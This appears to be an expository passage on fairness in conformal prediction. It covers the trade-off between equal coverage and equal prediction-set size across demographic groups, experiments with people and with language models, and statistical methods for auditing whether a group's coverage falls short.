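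Clients only need to send counts for each group, such as how many of its members have scores at or below a trial threshold. The server uses these counts to compute an upper and a lower bound on each group's coverage. With K clients and N relevant calibration examples of a group, the bounds are about 2K/N apart when coverage is close to 100%. For a maximum gap of c, each group therefore needs at least 2K/c examples with the favourable label across all clients to avoid the extreme case. This assumes that the clients' deployment shares roughly match their shares of the calibration data. With ten clients and a maximum gap of five percentage points, each group needs at least 400 examples.

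## Does equal coverage treat groups equally?

Group-wise calibration gives groups A and B the same 90% coverage, but group B's intervals are then three times as wide as group A's. Wider intervals are less useful to a doctor, so they may still serve group B less well. Researchers disagree about whether it matters more for groups to have the same coverage (equalised coverage) or the same average prediction set size (equalised set size).

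### The case for equal coverage

*With Malice Toward None* (Romano, Barber and colleagues, 2020) makes the main argument for equal coverage. It separates the statistical task of reporting what the data show from the policy decision of what to do about it. On this view, a "90% interval" should contain the truth 90% of the time in every group. A wide interval just means that the model can't predict precisely. If the model predicts poorly for one group, equal coverage makes this visible, because that group's intervals become wider.

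Their example uses a 2016 American survey of medical spending and care, with 15,656 people. A neural network predicted each person's use of medical services on a logarithmic scale. The groups were white and non-white people. The table gives averages over 40 random splits of the data at a 90% coverage target. "Fixed" intervals have the same length for everyone who shares a threshold. "Adaptive" intervals start from the network's low and high estimates for each person.

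| Intervals | Threshold | Coverage: non-white, white | Average length: non-white, white |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | Pooled | 92.0%, 87.1% | 2.91, 2.91 |
| Fixed | Group-wise | 90.4%, 90.2% | 2.74, 3.15 |
| Adaptive | Pooled | 90.5%, 89.4% | 2.53, 3.08 |
| Adaptive | Group-wise | 90.2%, 90.1% | 2.53, 3.10 |

In the first row, everyone gets an interval of the same length, and white people are covered too rarely. Group-wise thresholds correct this by lengthening white people's intervals and shortening everyone else's. But the third row, which uses no group-wise calibration, has almost the same difference in length between groups as the fourth. White people's use of medical services was harder for this network to predict, so any intervals that reflect this difficulty will be longer for them.

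Romano and colleagues expected the objection that unequal lengths are themselves unfair, and their answer changed. The preprint, *With Malice Towards None* (Romano, Barber and colleagues, 2019), suggested that intervals with both equal coverage and equal length might be a landmark of truly "fair" treatment. In the 2020 version, they dropped that sentence and warned against assuming that a fair procedure must produce equal lengths. They distinguished properties that one should require, such as equal coverage, from those that are merely desirable, such as equal length. Statisticians make the same distinction in a hypothesis test when they require a limit on false positives and then want as few false negatives as possible.

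### The case for equal set sizes

Cresswell, Kumar and colleagues (2024) object in *Conformal Prediction Sets Can Cause Disparate Impact* that coverage is not an outcome. When a person uses a prediction set to make a decision, the people affected care about whether the decision is right. Earlier experiments had suggested that the size of the sets affects human accuracy more than their coverage does.

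One argument against equalising coverage is that it could widen the gap in the quality of decisions between groups. When one group is harder to predict than another, a pooled threshold tends to cover the harder group too rarely. With the model and score fixed, the only way to raise that group's coverage is to add labels to its prediction sets. Equalising coverage also removes labels from the easier group's sets, so the easier group gets short, helpful sets while the harder group gets long ones.

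To test this, they recruited 600 people online and registered their hypotheses and analysis in advance. Each of three tasks had 200 participants, split evenly between four conditions: no prediction sets, sets from a pooled threshold, sets from group-wise thresholds, and sets from a method called average-k. Average-k also uses one threshold for everyone but chooses it to reach a given average set size. All three kinds of set were designed for 90% coverage, and participants were told this figure. Each participant answered 50 test questions, choosing exactly one label for each.

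The first task was to name a person's occupation from a photograph in the FACET dataset, shown for one second (20 occupations, four age categories). The second was to name an occupation from a short biography in the Bias in Bios dataset (ten occupations, two genders). The third was to recognise the emotion in an actor's voice from the RAVDESS dataset (eight emotions, two genders).

Cresswell and colleagues measured benefit with odds, the probability of a right answer divided by the probability of a wrong one. After adjusting for question difficulty, they divided each group's odds with prediction sets by its odds without them. The "benefit ratio" in the table is this figure for the most-helped group divided by the figure for the least-helped one, so a ratio of 1 means all groups benefited equally.

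| Task | Method | Gap in coverage | Gap in average set size | Benefit ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | Average-k | 5.8 points | 1.10 labels | 1.11 |
| Photographs | Pooled | 11.4 points | 0.75 labels | 1.26 |
| Photographs | Group-wise | 2.6 points | 3.16 labels | 1.51 |
| Biographies | Average-k | 3.3 points | 0.01 labels | 1.34 |
| Biographies | Pooled | 2.7 points | 0.03 labels | 1.12 |
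| Biographies | Group-wise | 0.0 points | 0.43 labels | 1.33 |
| Voices | Average-k | 2.8 points | 0.12 labels | 1.02 |
| Voices | Pooled | 3.9 points | 0.07 labels | 1.01 |
| Voices | Group-wise | 0.6 points | 0.71 labels | 1.28 |

In all three tasks, group-wise thresholds gave the smallest gap in coverage between groups but the largest gap in set size. They also spread the benefit less evenly than a pooled threshold. With the voice recordings, for example, pooled sets raised the odds of a right answer by 34% for female voices and 36% for male voices, while group-wise sets raised them by 43% for female voices and 12% for male voices.

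Some of these differences may be chance. The ratio always has the most-helped group in the numerator, so noise pushes it above 1. In the two tasks with two groups, each condition produced about 1,250 answers per group. A rough calculation that treats the answers as independent gives an average ratio of about 1.1 even if both groups benefit equally. The ratios of 1.28 and 1.33 are about two standard errors above 1, but 1.12 could easily be noise. The photographs give weaker evidence. Group-wise sets seemed to lower the odds for pictures of older people by 9%, but this effect was not statistically significant and was based on only about 160 answers per condition. Cresswell and colleagues rely mainly on the agreement between the three tasks.

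The results for the biographies also show that equal set size is not a complete standard. Average-k gave men's and women's biographies almost the same average set size, yet its benefit ratio was 1.34, as high as the group-wise method's. The benefit to participants also correlated with how often a set contained just one label, which average size does not measure.

Help can benefit groups unequally without leaving anyone worse off than they would be without it. Group-wise sets raised the odds by 91% for women's biographies and 44% for men's, while pooled sets raised them by 46% and 63%, respectively. The pooled sets spread the benefit more evenly, but the group-wise sets helped more on average.

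### Language models in place of participants

Human experiments are expensive, so Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Procedure*, gave prediction sets to language models and measured how much the models' answers improved. The original experiments cost about £1,500 in participant payments, while 60,000 answers from a language model cost as little as one dollar. They first checked whether the models reproduced the human results.

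| Task | Benefit ratio with people: pooled, group-wise | Benefit ratio with language models: pooled, group-wise |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 1.26, 1.51 | 1.09, 1.38 |
| Biographies | 1.12, 1.33 | 1.07, 1.08 |
| Voices | 1.01, 1.28 | 1.11, 1.79 |

With language models, as with people, the group-wise method gave less even results across groups in all three tasks, but the sizes of the effects did not match. A random ordering of the two methods would agree with the human results in all three tasks one time in eight, and for the biographies the two ratios are nearly equal. Liu and colleagues therefore present the language models as a cheap first check, not a replacement for human studies.

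They then compared five conformal methods on these tasks and a fourth, in which the model predicts income brackets and the groups are defined by race. Group-wise calibration never gave the most even benefit. Within each task, the benefit tended to be more even under methods with a smaller gap in set size and less even under those with a smaller gap in coverage.

Each of these trends is based on five methods. The methods that narrowed one gap also tended to widen the other, so the two trends are not separate pieces of evidence. They do not establish that set size causes the difference, a question Liu and colleagues leave to future work. The study shares two authors with the human experiments, so a replication by another team would be valuable.

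As a compromise, they prefer to cluster labels with similar scores, as Ding and colleagues do, regardless of the person's demographic group. For the biographies and voices, the gap in set size between women and men was smallest with two clusters of labels. Clustering generally improved accuracy by a useful amount and benefited groups fairly evenly, but it does not guarantee coverage for each demographic group.

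Researchers still disagree about equalised coverage after these experiments. *Counterfactually Fair Conformal Prediction* (2025) cites the experiments as a reason to look for other definitions of fairness. *Fair Conformal Classification via Learning Representation-Based Groups* (2026) describes equalised coverage as a "pragmatic compromise" for groups that need protection.

### Why both aims usually conflict

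Equal coverage and equal interval widths conflict for groups A and B. Covering 90% of each group requires half-widths of 1.645 for A and 4.935 for B, while a half-width of 2.37 for both groups covers 98.2% of A and 57.1% of B.

Gao and colleagues prove two more general results. Their Theorem 3 starts from equal coverage and makes three assumptions:

- Each group's scores have a continuous distribution.
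- Raising a group's threshold never makes its average set smaller.
- There is a reference group, and at least one other group needs a threshold as high or higher to reach the target. At the reference group's threshold, all such groups already have larger average sets than the reference group.

The groups that need a higher threshold already have larger sets at the reference group's threshold. Raising the threshold to a group's own level cannot shrink its sets. When that group and the reference group both have exactly 90% coverage, their average set sizes therefore differ by at least as much as they did at the reference group's threshold.

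Groups A and B do not satisfy the third assumption when the score is the absolute residual, because any shared threshold gives them equal widths. The conclusion still holds, since a higher threshold always means a wider interval. With correctly scaled residuals, the groups do satisfy the assumption, because group B's intervals are then three times as wide at the threshold both groups share. Both aims can be met only if the differences cancel, for instance when a group needs a higher threshold but has smaller sets at any given threshold.

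Theorem 4 goes in the other direction. Let λ_g be group g's average set size when its coverage is exactly 1 − α, and suppose we now move every group to a common size λ. Between the group's old and new thresholds, the density of its scores must be at least some positive number m_g, and its average set size must grow no faster than a rate V_g. Then

- if λ_g < λ, the group's coverage is at least 1 − α + (m_g/V_g)(λ − λ_g);
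- if λ_g > λ, its coverage is at most 1 − α − (m_g/V_g)(λ_g − λ).

To change group g's size from λ_g to λ, its threshold must move by at least |λ − λ_g|/V_g. This changes the group's coverage by the share of its scores that the threshold passes, which is at least m_g|λ − λ_g|/V_g. If the common size λ lies between two groups' original sizes, one group's coverage ends up above the target and the other's below it.

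If we measure interval size by half-width, V_g is 1 for groups A and B. With a common half-width of 2.37, the theorem implies that coverage is at least 93.5% in group A and at most 72.4% in group B. It therefore guarantees a gap of at least 21 points, about half the actual gap of 41 points.

Neither theorem rules out equal sizes with *at least* 90% coverage for everyone. A half-width of 4.935 for all patients would achieve this, but group A's intervals would be three times as wide as necessary and would cover almost every outcome. Romano and colleagues warn that equal lengths may be possible only in this artificial way, by making statements about one group less precise. They want users and policymakers, not just data analysts, to take part in such a choice.

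### How large the trade-off is in real data

Gao and colleagues measured the trade-off on the three datasets they had used to study pooled thresholds. They first replaced the pooled threshold with group-wise ones and measured how much each group's average set size changed. They then chose thresholds that gave every group the same average set size and measured how far each group's coverage moved from its level under group-wise thresholds. Both figures in the table are root-mean-square averages over groups, at a 90% coverage target.

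| Dataset | Change in set size, pooled to group-wise | Coverage error after equalising sizes |
|---|---|---|
| Bias in Bios (two genders) | 0.0051 labels | 0.0017 |
| MultiNLI (ten genres of text) | 0.0532 labels | 0.0209 |
| FACET (four age categories) | 0.1717 labels | 0.0199 |

Forcing prediction sets to be the same size across groups moves coverage further from the target than a pooled threshold does in all three datasets. The coverage errors are 0.17, 2.09 and 1.99 percentage points with equal sizes, compared with 0.15, 1.5 and 0.83 points with pooling. In these datasets, pooling is therefore a compromise between equal coverage and equal set sizes.

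The conflict is negligible for Bias in Bios, where the sets averaged barely more than one label and the two genders needed nearly the same threshold. In the human experiments, however, group-wise thresholds on the same dataset produced a set-size gap of 0.43 labels. Those experiments used a different model and score, so the dataset alone does not determine how much set sizes differ under equal coverage.

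### When a better model helps

Romano and colleagues recommend responding to unequal interval lengths by improving the predictions for the harder group. More data, more informative features or a better algorithm can reduce the differences in both coverage and length. If a new model halved the standard deviation of group B's residuals from 3 to 1.5, the coverage gap under a pooled threshold would fall from 41 points to about 16. The difference between the group-wise half-widths would fall from 3.29 to 0.82.

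This remedy has limits. Outcomes may really vary more in one group, as blood pressure does in group B, and privacy or cost may prevent a hospital from collecting more data on a small minority.

Average set size may also differ between groups because one group has more hard cases. Suppose easy cases get one label and hard cases get three, regardless of group. A group with 80% easy cases then averages 1.4 labels, and one with 40% averages 2.2. Equalising these averages would mean giving sets of different sizes to people whose cases are equally hard.

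Gao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Tilted Mondrian*, examine this effect by reweighting the groups so that their cases are more alike. They looked for education levels at which the size gap ran in the opposite direction to the overall gap. In a task of predicting occupations from 2014 American census data, reweighting reduced the number of strong reversals from 94 to one.

The same paper proposes a method for reducing gaps inside such categories while keeping the coverage guarantee for each group. The method uses separate data to raise or lower the scores in chosen categories, then calibrates each group as usual. In Bias in Bios, the largest coverage gap between men and women in the same occupation fell from 16.1 to 9.0 percentage points, and the sets grew by only 0.012 labels on average. A version aimed at set size had smaller effects. In the census task, the largest size gap at one level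 of education fell from 0.180 to 0.142 labels. Neither version removes the conflict between equal coverage and equal set size for the groups as a whole.

### How the use of the sets affects the choice

Participants in the human experiments had to pick one label, and a long list is not much help with that. A long list is more useful to a doctor who can order another test, because it shows that the case is uncertain. A short list that omits the true diagnosis would falsely reassure the doctor. Equal coverage is more valuable in this setting, although patients in the harder group may have to undergo more tests.

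Coverage also matters when someone plans for the worst case. *Prediction Sets for Counterfactual Decisions* (2026) describes a cautious rule that forms a prediction set for the outcome of each possible action and picks the action whose worst predicted outcome is best. If the chosen action's set contains the true outcome, the result is no worse than the worst case planned for. If that set covers only 57% of outcomes in group B, this guarantee doesn't hold for the other 43%. Narrowing group B's intervals would make the predicted worst case look better without making the plans safer.

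Other definitions of equality may suit other uses. *Equal Opportunity of Coverage in Fair Regression* (2023) proposes equal coverage for people with the same true outcome, such as men and women with the same income. This also generally conflicts with equalised coverage. Suppose coverage is 95% for low earners and 80% for high earners, whatever their gender. If 10% of women and 40% of men are high earners, overall coverage is 93.5% for women and 89% for men.

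Liu and colleagues therefore advise deciding which kind of equality is essential before building the system, and checking both the prediction sets and the decisions people make with them. Their advice to prioritize equal set sizes suits systems like those in their experiments, where a person must choose a single answer and benefits most from a short list.

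## How can one tell whether a group is being missed?

Overall coverage near the target does not show whether any particular group is well covered. Angelopoulos and Bates point out that overall coverage is exactly 90% if the prediction sets always contain the true answer for nine-tenths of the population and never for the rest. Finding out whether a group is being missed requires counting the misses in that group.

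One can estimate a group's coverage by taking m labelled cases from the group, not used in training or calibration, and computing the share whose prediction set contains the true answer. If the group's true coverage is c, this share has a standard error of √(c(1 − c)/m). With 400 test cases and 90% coverage, the standard error is 1.5 percentage points, so sampling error alone could easily produce an estimate anywhere from 87% to 93%.

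A small sample can reveal a large shortfall in coverage. Suppose a hospital follows up 30 patients from group B of the two-group example, whose coverage under the pooled threshold is 57%. If coverage were 90%, about three patients would have outcomes outside their intervals, and the chance of seven or more misses would be 2.6%. At 57% coverage, that chance is 99%.

A shortfall of three points is much harder to detect. A test that raises a false alarm 5% of the time and detects 87% coverage four times out of five needs about 670 cases from the group. If the group makes up a fifth of all patients, the hospital has to follow up about 3,350 patients to get that many.

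### Three causes of a low reading

A group's measured coverage can be low because of chance in the test cases, an unlucky calibration sample, or a real difference between the group's scores and everyone else's. The table shows how more data affects each of these.

| Cause | Typical size | With more test cases | After recalibrating on new data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test noise | 1.5 points with 400 test cases | Shrinks | Stays the same size |
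| Unlucky calibration sample | 2.1 points for a group's own threshold from 200 points | Remains | Changes at random |
| Different score distribution | 33 points for group B under the pooled threshold | Remains | Remains |

If a hospital sets a group's threshold from 200 calibration points and tests it on 400 more cases, chance variation in the two samples gives the measured coverage a standard deviation of 2.6 points. A measurement of 86% would therefore not be very surprising. But a threshold that gives low coverage by chance still does harm, because the group's coverage stays too low until the hospital recalibrates.

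Zhong, Tai and colleagues combine the three causes in one bound on a group's measured coverage. One term shrinks as the calibration set grows, and another shrinks as the group's test sample grows. The third term, the gap between the group's score distribution and the pooled one, does not shrink as either sample grows.

Angelopoulos and Bates recommend repeating the check on at least 100 random splits of the labelled data into calibration and test sets. This takes little computation, because a case counts as covered when its score is at or below the threshold, so the scores can be stored once and reshuffled. Averaging removes the luck of a single split, but not the uncertainty from having few patients. If a hospital has only 40 labelled patients from a group, every split reuses the same 40, and the average coverage is still uncertain by roughly five percentage points.

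### Comparing scores before deployment

Calibration data can show a real difference in coverage between groups before any patient receives an interval. The share of a group's calibration scores at or below the pooled threshold estimates that group's coverage. Of 200 calibration patients from group B, about 114 would have scores at or below the threshold of 2.37, for an estimated coverage of 57% with a standard error of 3.5 points. The same scores helped to set the threshold, but with 1,000 calibration points this has little effect on the estimate.

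The groups' own thresholds also indicate the size of the problem. Zhong, Wang and colleagues prove that when a group's own threshold q_g is above the pooled threshold q, and the density f_g of its scores does not rise between them, then

f_g(q_g) × (q_g − q) ≤ shortfall ≤ f_g(q) × (q_g − q).

The pooled threshold and group B's own threshold are 2.57 apart, and the density of group B's scores falls from 0.195 to 0.069 between them, so group B's coverage must be between 18 and 50 percentage points below the target.

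A check for missed groups applies only to cases like those in the calibration data. In the audit of vision-language models, thresholds based on photographs were almost unrelated to those needed for drawings.

### A benchmark with rare classes

Singh, Srikantha and Lakhanpal (2026), in *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention*, measured coverage of the rarer class in 15 public datasets with yes-or-no labels. The datasets record events such as credit default, card fraud, truck failures and hospital readmissions, and the rarer class makes up between 0.17% and 30% of each. For each dataset, they trained seven kinds of model with three treatments of the predicted probabilities and ten random splits, for a total of 3,150 runs with a target coverage of 90%.

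| Method | Coverage of the rarer class | Labels per set | Cases without a single answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled threshold, score of 1 minus the probability | 30.5% | 1.04 | 12.5% |
| Pooled threshold, cumulative score | 55.6% | 1.09 | 19.8% |
| Pooled threshold, cumulative score with a penalty for long lists | 48.7% | 1.07 | 15.7% |
| Separate threshold for each class | 92.2% | 1.36 | 38.3% |

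Coverage was lowest for failures of a truck's air-pressure system, at 0.8% with gradient-boosted trees. It was 4.0% for dangerous seismic events in mines and 7.6% for faulty software modules. Tursunbadalov and Tursunbadalov found the same pattern in chemical compounds.

The class sizes explain why the average is so low. In nine of the 15 datasets, the rarer class makes up less than 10% of the data, so a 90% overall guarantee can hold even if that class is never covered. For credit default, where the rarer class makes up 22.1% of the data, its lowest possible coverage is 55%, and the benchmark measured 57.7%. Averaged over all 15 datasets, the lowest possible coverage is about 18%.

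Separate thresholds solve the coverage problem, but more than a third of cases then get both labels or neither. Singh and colleagues propose sending these cases to a human reviewer.

The improvement of 61.7 points is large enough to leave little doubt about its direction. But the reported p-value of about 10⁻⁸² is too small, because its calculation counts 315 combinations of dataset, model and probability treatment as independent evidence when they come from only 15 datasets. Results for single datasets can also be imprecise. The satellite dataset, for example, contains only about 50 oil spills, which every split divides between training, calibration and testing.

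### Testing many groups at once

When an audit covers many groups, the lowest measured coverage looks bad even if no group is being missed. Suppose 50 groups have 100 test cases each and all have a true coverage of exactly 90%. The lowest measured coverage will average about 83%, and it will be 82% or less in about four audits out of ten.

The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted false-alarm rate by the number of groups. Keeping the chance of any false alarm at 5% across the 50 tests limits each test to a rate of 0.1%. With 100 test cases, a group is then flagged only if it has at least 21 misses, so a group with 85% coverage would usually go undetected.

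The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less strict. It limits the expected share of false alarms among the groups flagged, and works as follows:

1. For each group, compute a p-value, the chance of a reading at least this low if the group's coverage were on target.
2. Sort the K p-values from smallest to largest.
3. Find the largest i for which the i-th p-value is at most i/K times the permitted share of false alarms.
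4. Flag the groups with the i smallest p-values.

With 50 groups and a permitted 10% share of false flags, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure would flag all five groups if five had p-values of 0.01 or less. Bonferroni at 10% would require each p-value to be 0.002 or less. Cherian and Candès (2023) prove in *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing* that the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure works in large samples for yes-or-no outcomes such as coverage, even if the groups overlap.

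With enough data, even a harmless gap of 0.2 points becomes statistically significant, so an audit should set a tolerance in advance. *Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026) compares tests that use such a tolerance in simulations with 26 groups of about 38 observations each. One test, CEL, found more true violations than the usual t-test, especially when the data were skewed. However, the simulated outcomes were continuous, so the comparison may not carry over to coverage.

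Failing to flag a group does not show that its coverage is adequate. For that, Cherian and Candès compute lower bounds that hold for all groups at once:

1. Draw a new sample of the same size from the test data, with replacement.
2. For each group, compute how far coverage in the new sample exceeds coverage in the original data, and scale the result by group size.
3. Record the largest of these values over all groups.
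4. Repeat many times and take the 95th percentile of the recorded values.
5. Undo the scaling for each group and subtract the result from its measured coverage.

Because step 3 takes the largest error over all groups, all the bounds hold at once in about 95% of large audits. In a simulated example with inputs from 0 to 5, Cherian and Candès bounded coverage for 1,275 overlapping intervals of the input. With 95% confidence, no interval of length 1 had coverage below 80.2%, and no interval of length 2 had coverage below 83.0%.

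Confirming that coverage is adequate takes far more data than detecting a large failure. In another of their simulations, with 1,600 test points, the method confirmed only 5.5% of the intervals whose coverage was above 90%. The bounds are also less reliable than stated in small samples. With 100 test points, bounds meant to all hold at once 90% of the time did so in 81.5% of trials.

Theory cannot replace these measurements. *A Few Observations on Sample-Conditional Coverage in Conformal Prediction* (2025) gives a version of Duchi's bound for overlapping groups with explicit constants. With 20 groups, 10,000 calibration points and a group that makes up a fifth of the population, the bound is more than 200 percentage points below the target coverage, so it does not rule out any level of coverage for that group.

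The Alzheimer's study shows how counting shortfalls can mislead. Its abstract reports that "population-level bands" gave high-risk groups too little coverage in 57 of 68 combinations of group, model and target. The paper later gives failure rates of 44% for the pooled threshold and 71% for separate ones, so the 57 apparently includes failures of either method. The count also treats any measured coverage more than one percentage point below the target as a failure. If visits were independent, a group with 45 test visits and a true coverage of 90% would be counted as a failure 47% of the time. The average shortfall of 6.1 points for clinical risk groups, which has a confidence interval, is much better evidence than the count.

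### When nobody has named the groups

An audit of named groups can overlook a problem in a group nobody thought of. A more general check, which Angelopoulos and Bates call size-stratified coverage, is to sort test cases by the size of their prediction sets, for instance into sets of one label, two labels and more than two, and report the lowest coverage among these categories. This can reveal an overconfident model, whose smallest sets miss too often. But it cannot reveal a missed group when all sets have the same size. In the two-group example, every interval has a half-width of 2.37, so the check reports only the overall coverage of 90%.

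Worst-slab coverage, introduced in *Knowing what you know* (2020), searches the inputs directly for regions with low coverage. A slab contains all inputs x for which a weighted sum of the features lies between two limits, a ≤ v·x ≤ b. The method tries many sets of weights v and reports the lowest coverage in any slab that holds at least a chosen share of the test data. It can find a badly covered region that depends on several features, but because it takes the lowest value from many slabs, the result can be low partly by chance.

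In *Conditional Coverage Diagnostics for Conformal Prediction*, Braun, Holzmüller and colleagues (2025) tested such measures on simulated data with eight features, only one of which affected how much the outcome varied. On 1,500 test points, they compared fixed-width intervals with ideal intervals that had 90% coverage at every input.

| Measure | Fixed-width intervals | Ideal intervals |
|---|---|---|
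| True average distance from 90% coverage | 9.8 points | 0 |
| Worst-slab coverage | 74.0% | 79.0% |
| Average distance from 90% among clusters of similar inputs | 1.6 points | 1.4 points |
| Learned diagnostic | 9.1 points | −0.5 points |

Worst-slab coverage suggested a serious failure even for the ideal intervals, and it was still unreliable with 50,000 test points. Clustering hid poor coverage because the clusters did not line up with the one feature that mattered, so each mixed well-covered and badly covered inputs. Sorting cases by their true outcome also made the ideal intervals look faulty, because extreme outcomes tend to fall outside any reasonable interval.

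The learned diagnostic in the last row trains a second model to predict the misses:

1. Record for each test case whether its prediction set covers the truth (z = 1) or misses it (z = 0).
2. Split the test cases into five parts. For each part, train a classifier on the other four to predict z from the input.
3. If the classifier predicts coverage above 90% for a case, score it z − 0.9. If it predicts coverage below 90%, score it 0.9 − z.
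4. Average these values over all test cases.

If coverage is 90% everywhere, the average is close to zero whatever the classifier predicts. Otherwise, a perfect classifier gives the average distance between coverage and the target. For groups A and B, this is 0.8 × 8.2 + 0.2 × 32.9 ≈ 13.1 points. A clearly positive result shows a problem, but a result near zero does not rule one out, because a worse classifier gives a lower value on average. If nothing in the inputs distinguishes group B from group A, no classifier can detect the difference in their coverage.

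The choice of classifier therefore matters. On eight real datasets, LightGBM, a fast method based on decision trees, found an average of 69% of the largest coverage error found by any method, while clustering found 34%. Braun and colleagues recommend LightGBM as the default.

*Conformal Prediction Assessment* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also trains a model to estimate coverage at each input, but it directly averages the distance between these estimates and the target coverage. The resulting index includes noise in the estimates, so it can be well above zero even when coverage is perfect. It is more useful for comparing methods. In four simulated settings with 2,000 data points, its ranking of nine interval methods had a correlation of 0.78 to 0.90 with the true ranking.

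They divide the index into under-coverage and over-coverage. When overall coverage is exactly on target, these two parts must be equal, as the surplus and shortfall of groups A and B are, so the division adds little. Two of their other figures, the share of cases with too little coverage and the average shortfall among those cases, are more informative. For groups A and B, these would be 20% and 32.9 points.

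A learned diagnostic can also help with repair. *Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift* (2026) trains a model to estimate where the original classifier is reliable. It then uses cutoffs on this estimate, such as 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, to divide the inputs into six partly overlapping groups, and calibrates them with the regression method of Gibbs and colleagues.

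### When group labels are missing or private

Many institutions lack complete records of race, sex or other groupings. *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?* (2025) points out that missing labels can change both the gaps an audit reports and the remedy it recommends. For instance, if the hardest cases in a group are the least likely to have a recorded label, the group's coverage will look better than it is.

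Auditors sometimes infer missing group labels from other data, such as names and addresses. Suppose this method correctly assigns 90% of group B but also assigns 10% of group A to group B. Among 1,000 patients, the inferred group B then contains 180 real members and 80 people from group A. Measured coverage for the inferred group is about 70%, although coverage for real members of group B is 57%.

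*How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* (2026) finds the same kind of shrinkage in regression estimates, even with accurate proxies. It also finds that a proxy with errors related to the model's errors can create a gap where none exists.

*Multiaccuracy and Multicalibration via Proxy Groups* (2025) uses a proxy's error rate to bound a model's errors in the true groups. Its results concern predicted probabilities, but counting gives similar bounds for coverage. In the example, the inferred group B has 79 misses and leaves out 20 members of the true group B. The true group therefore has at most 99 misses among its 200 patients, so its coverage is at least 50.5%. There is no useful upper bound on its coverage, because all 79 misses could belong to the 80 people from group A in the inferred group.

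When *Kandinsky Conformal Prediction* uses estimated probabilities of group membership instead of group labels, its guarantee holds for the true groups only if knowing a person's group would add no information about the score beyond what was used to estimate those probabilities. This condition fails if blood pressure varies more in group B for a reason missing from the records.

When clients cannot share their data, an audit needs only the number of test cases and the number covered for each group at each client. The auditor should calculate coverage separately for each client and weight it by that client's share of future cases. Suppose hospital A has 400 test patients and hospital B has 100, and pooling their counts gives 90% coverage. If half of all future patients will come from each hospital, the correct estimate is 77.7%, with a standard error of 2.5 points.

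Even counts can breach privacy. If a hospital has only one patient in a group, its counts would reveal whether that patient's prediction set missed the truth. Secure aggregation would protect the patient by showing the server only the totals across hospitals, but it would also hide which hospital has the problem.
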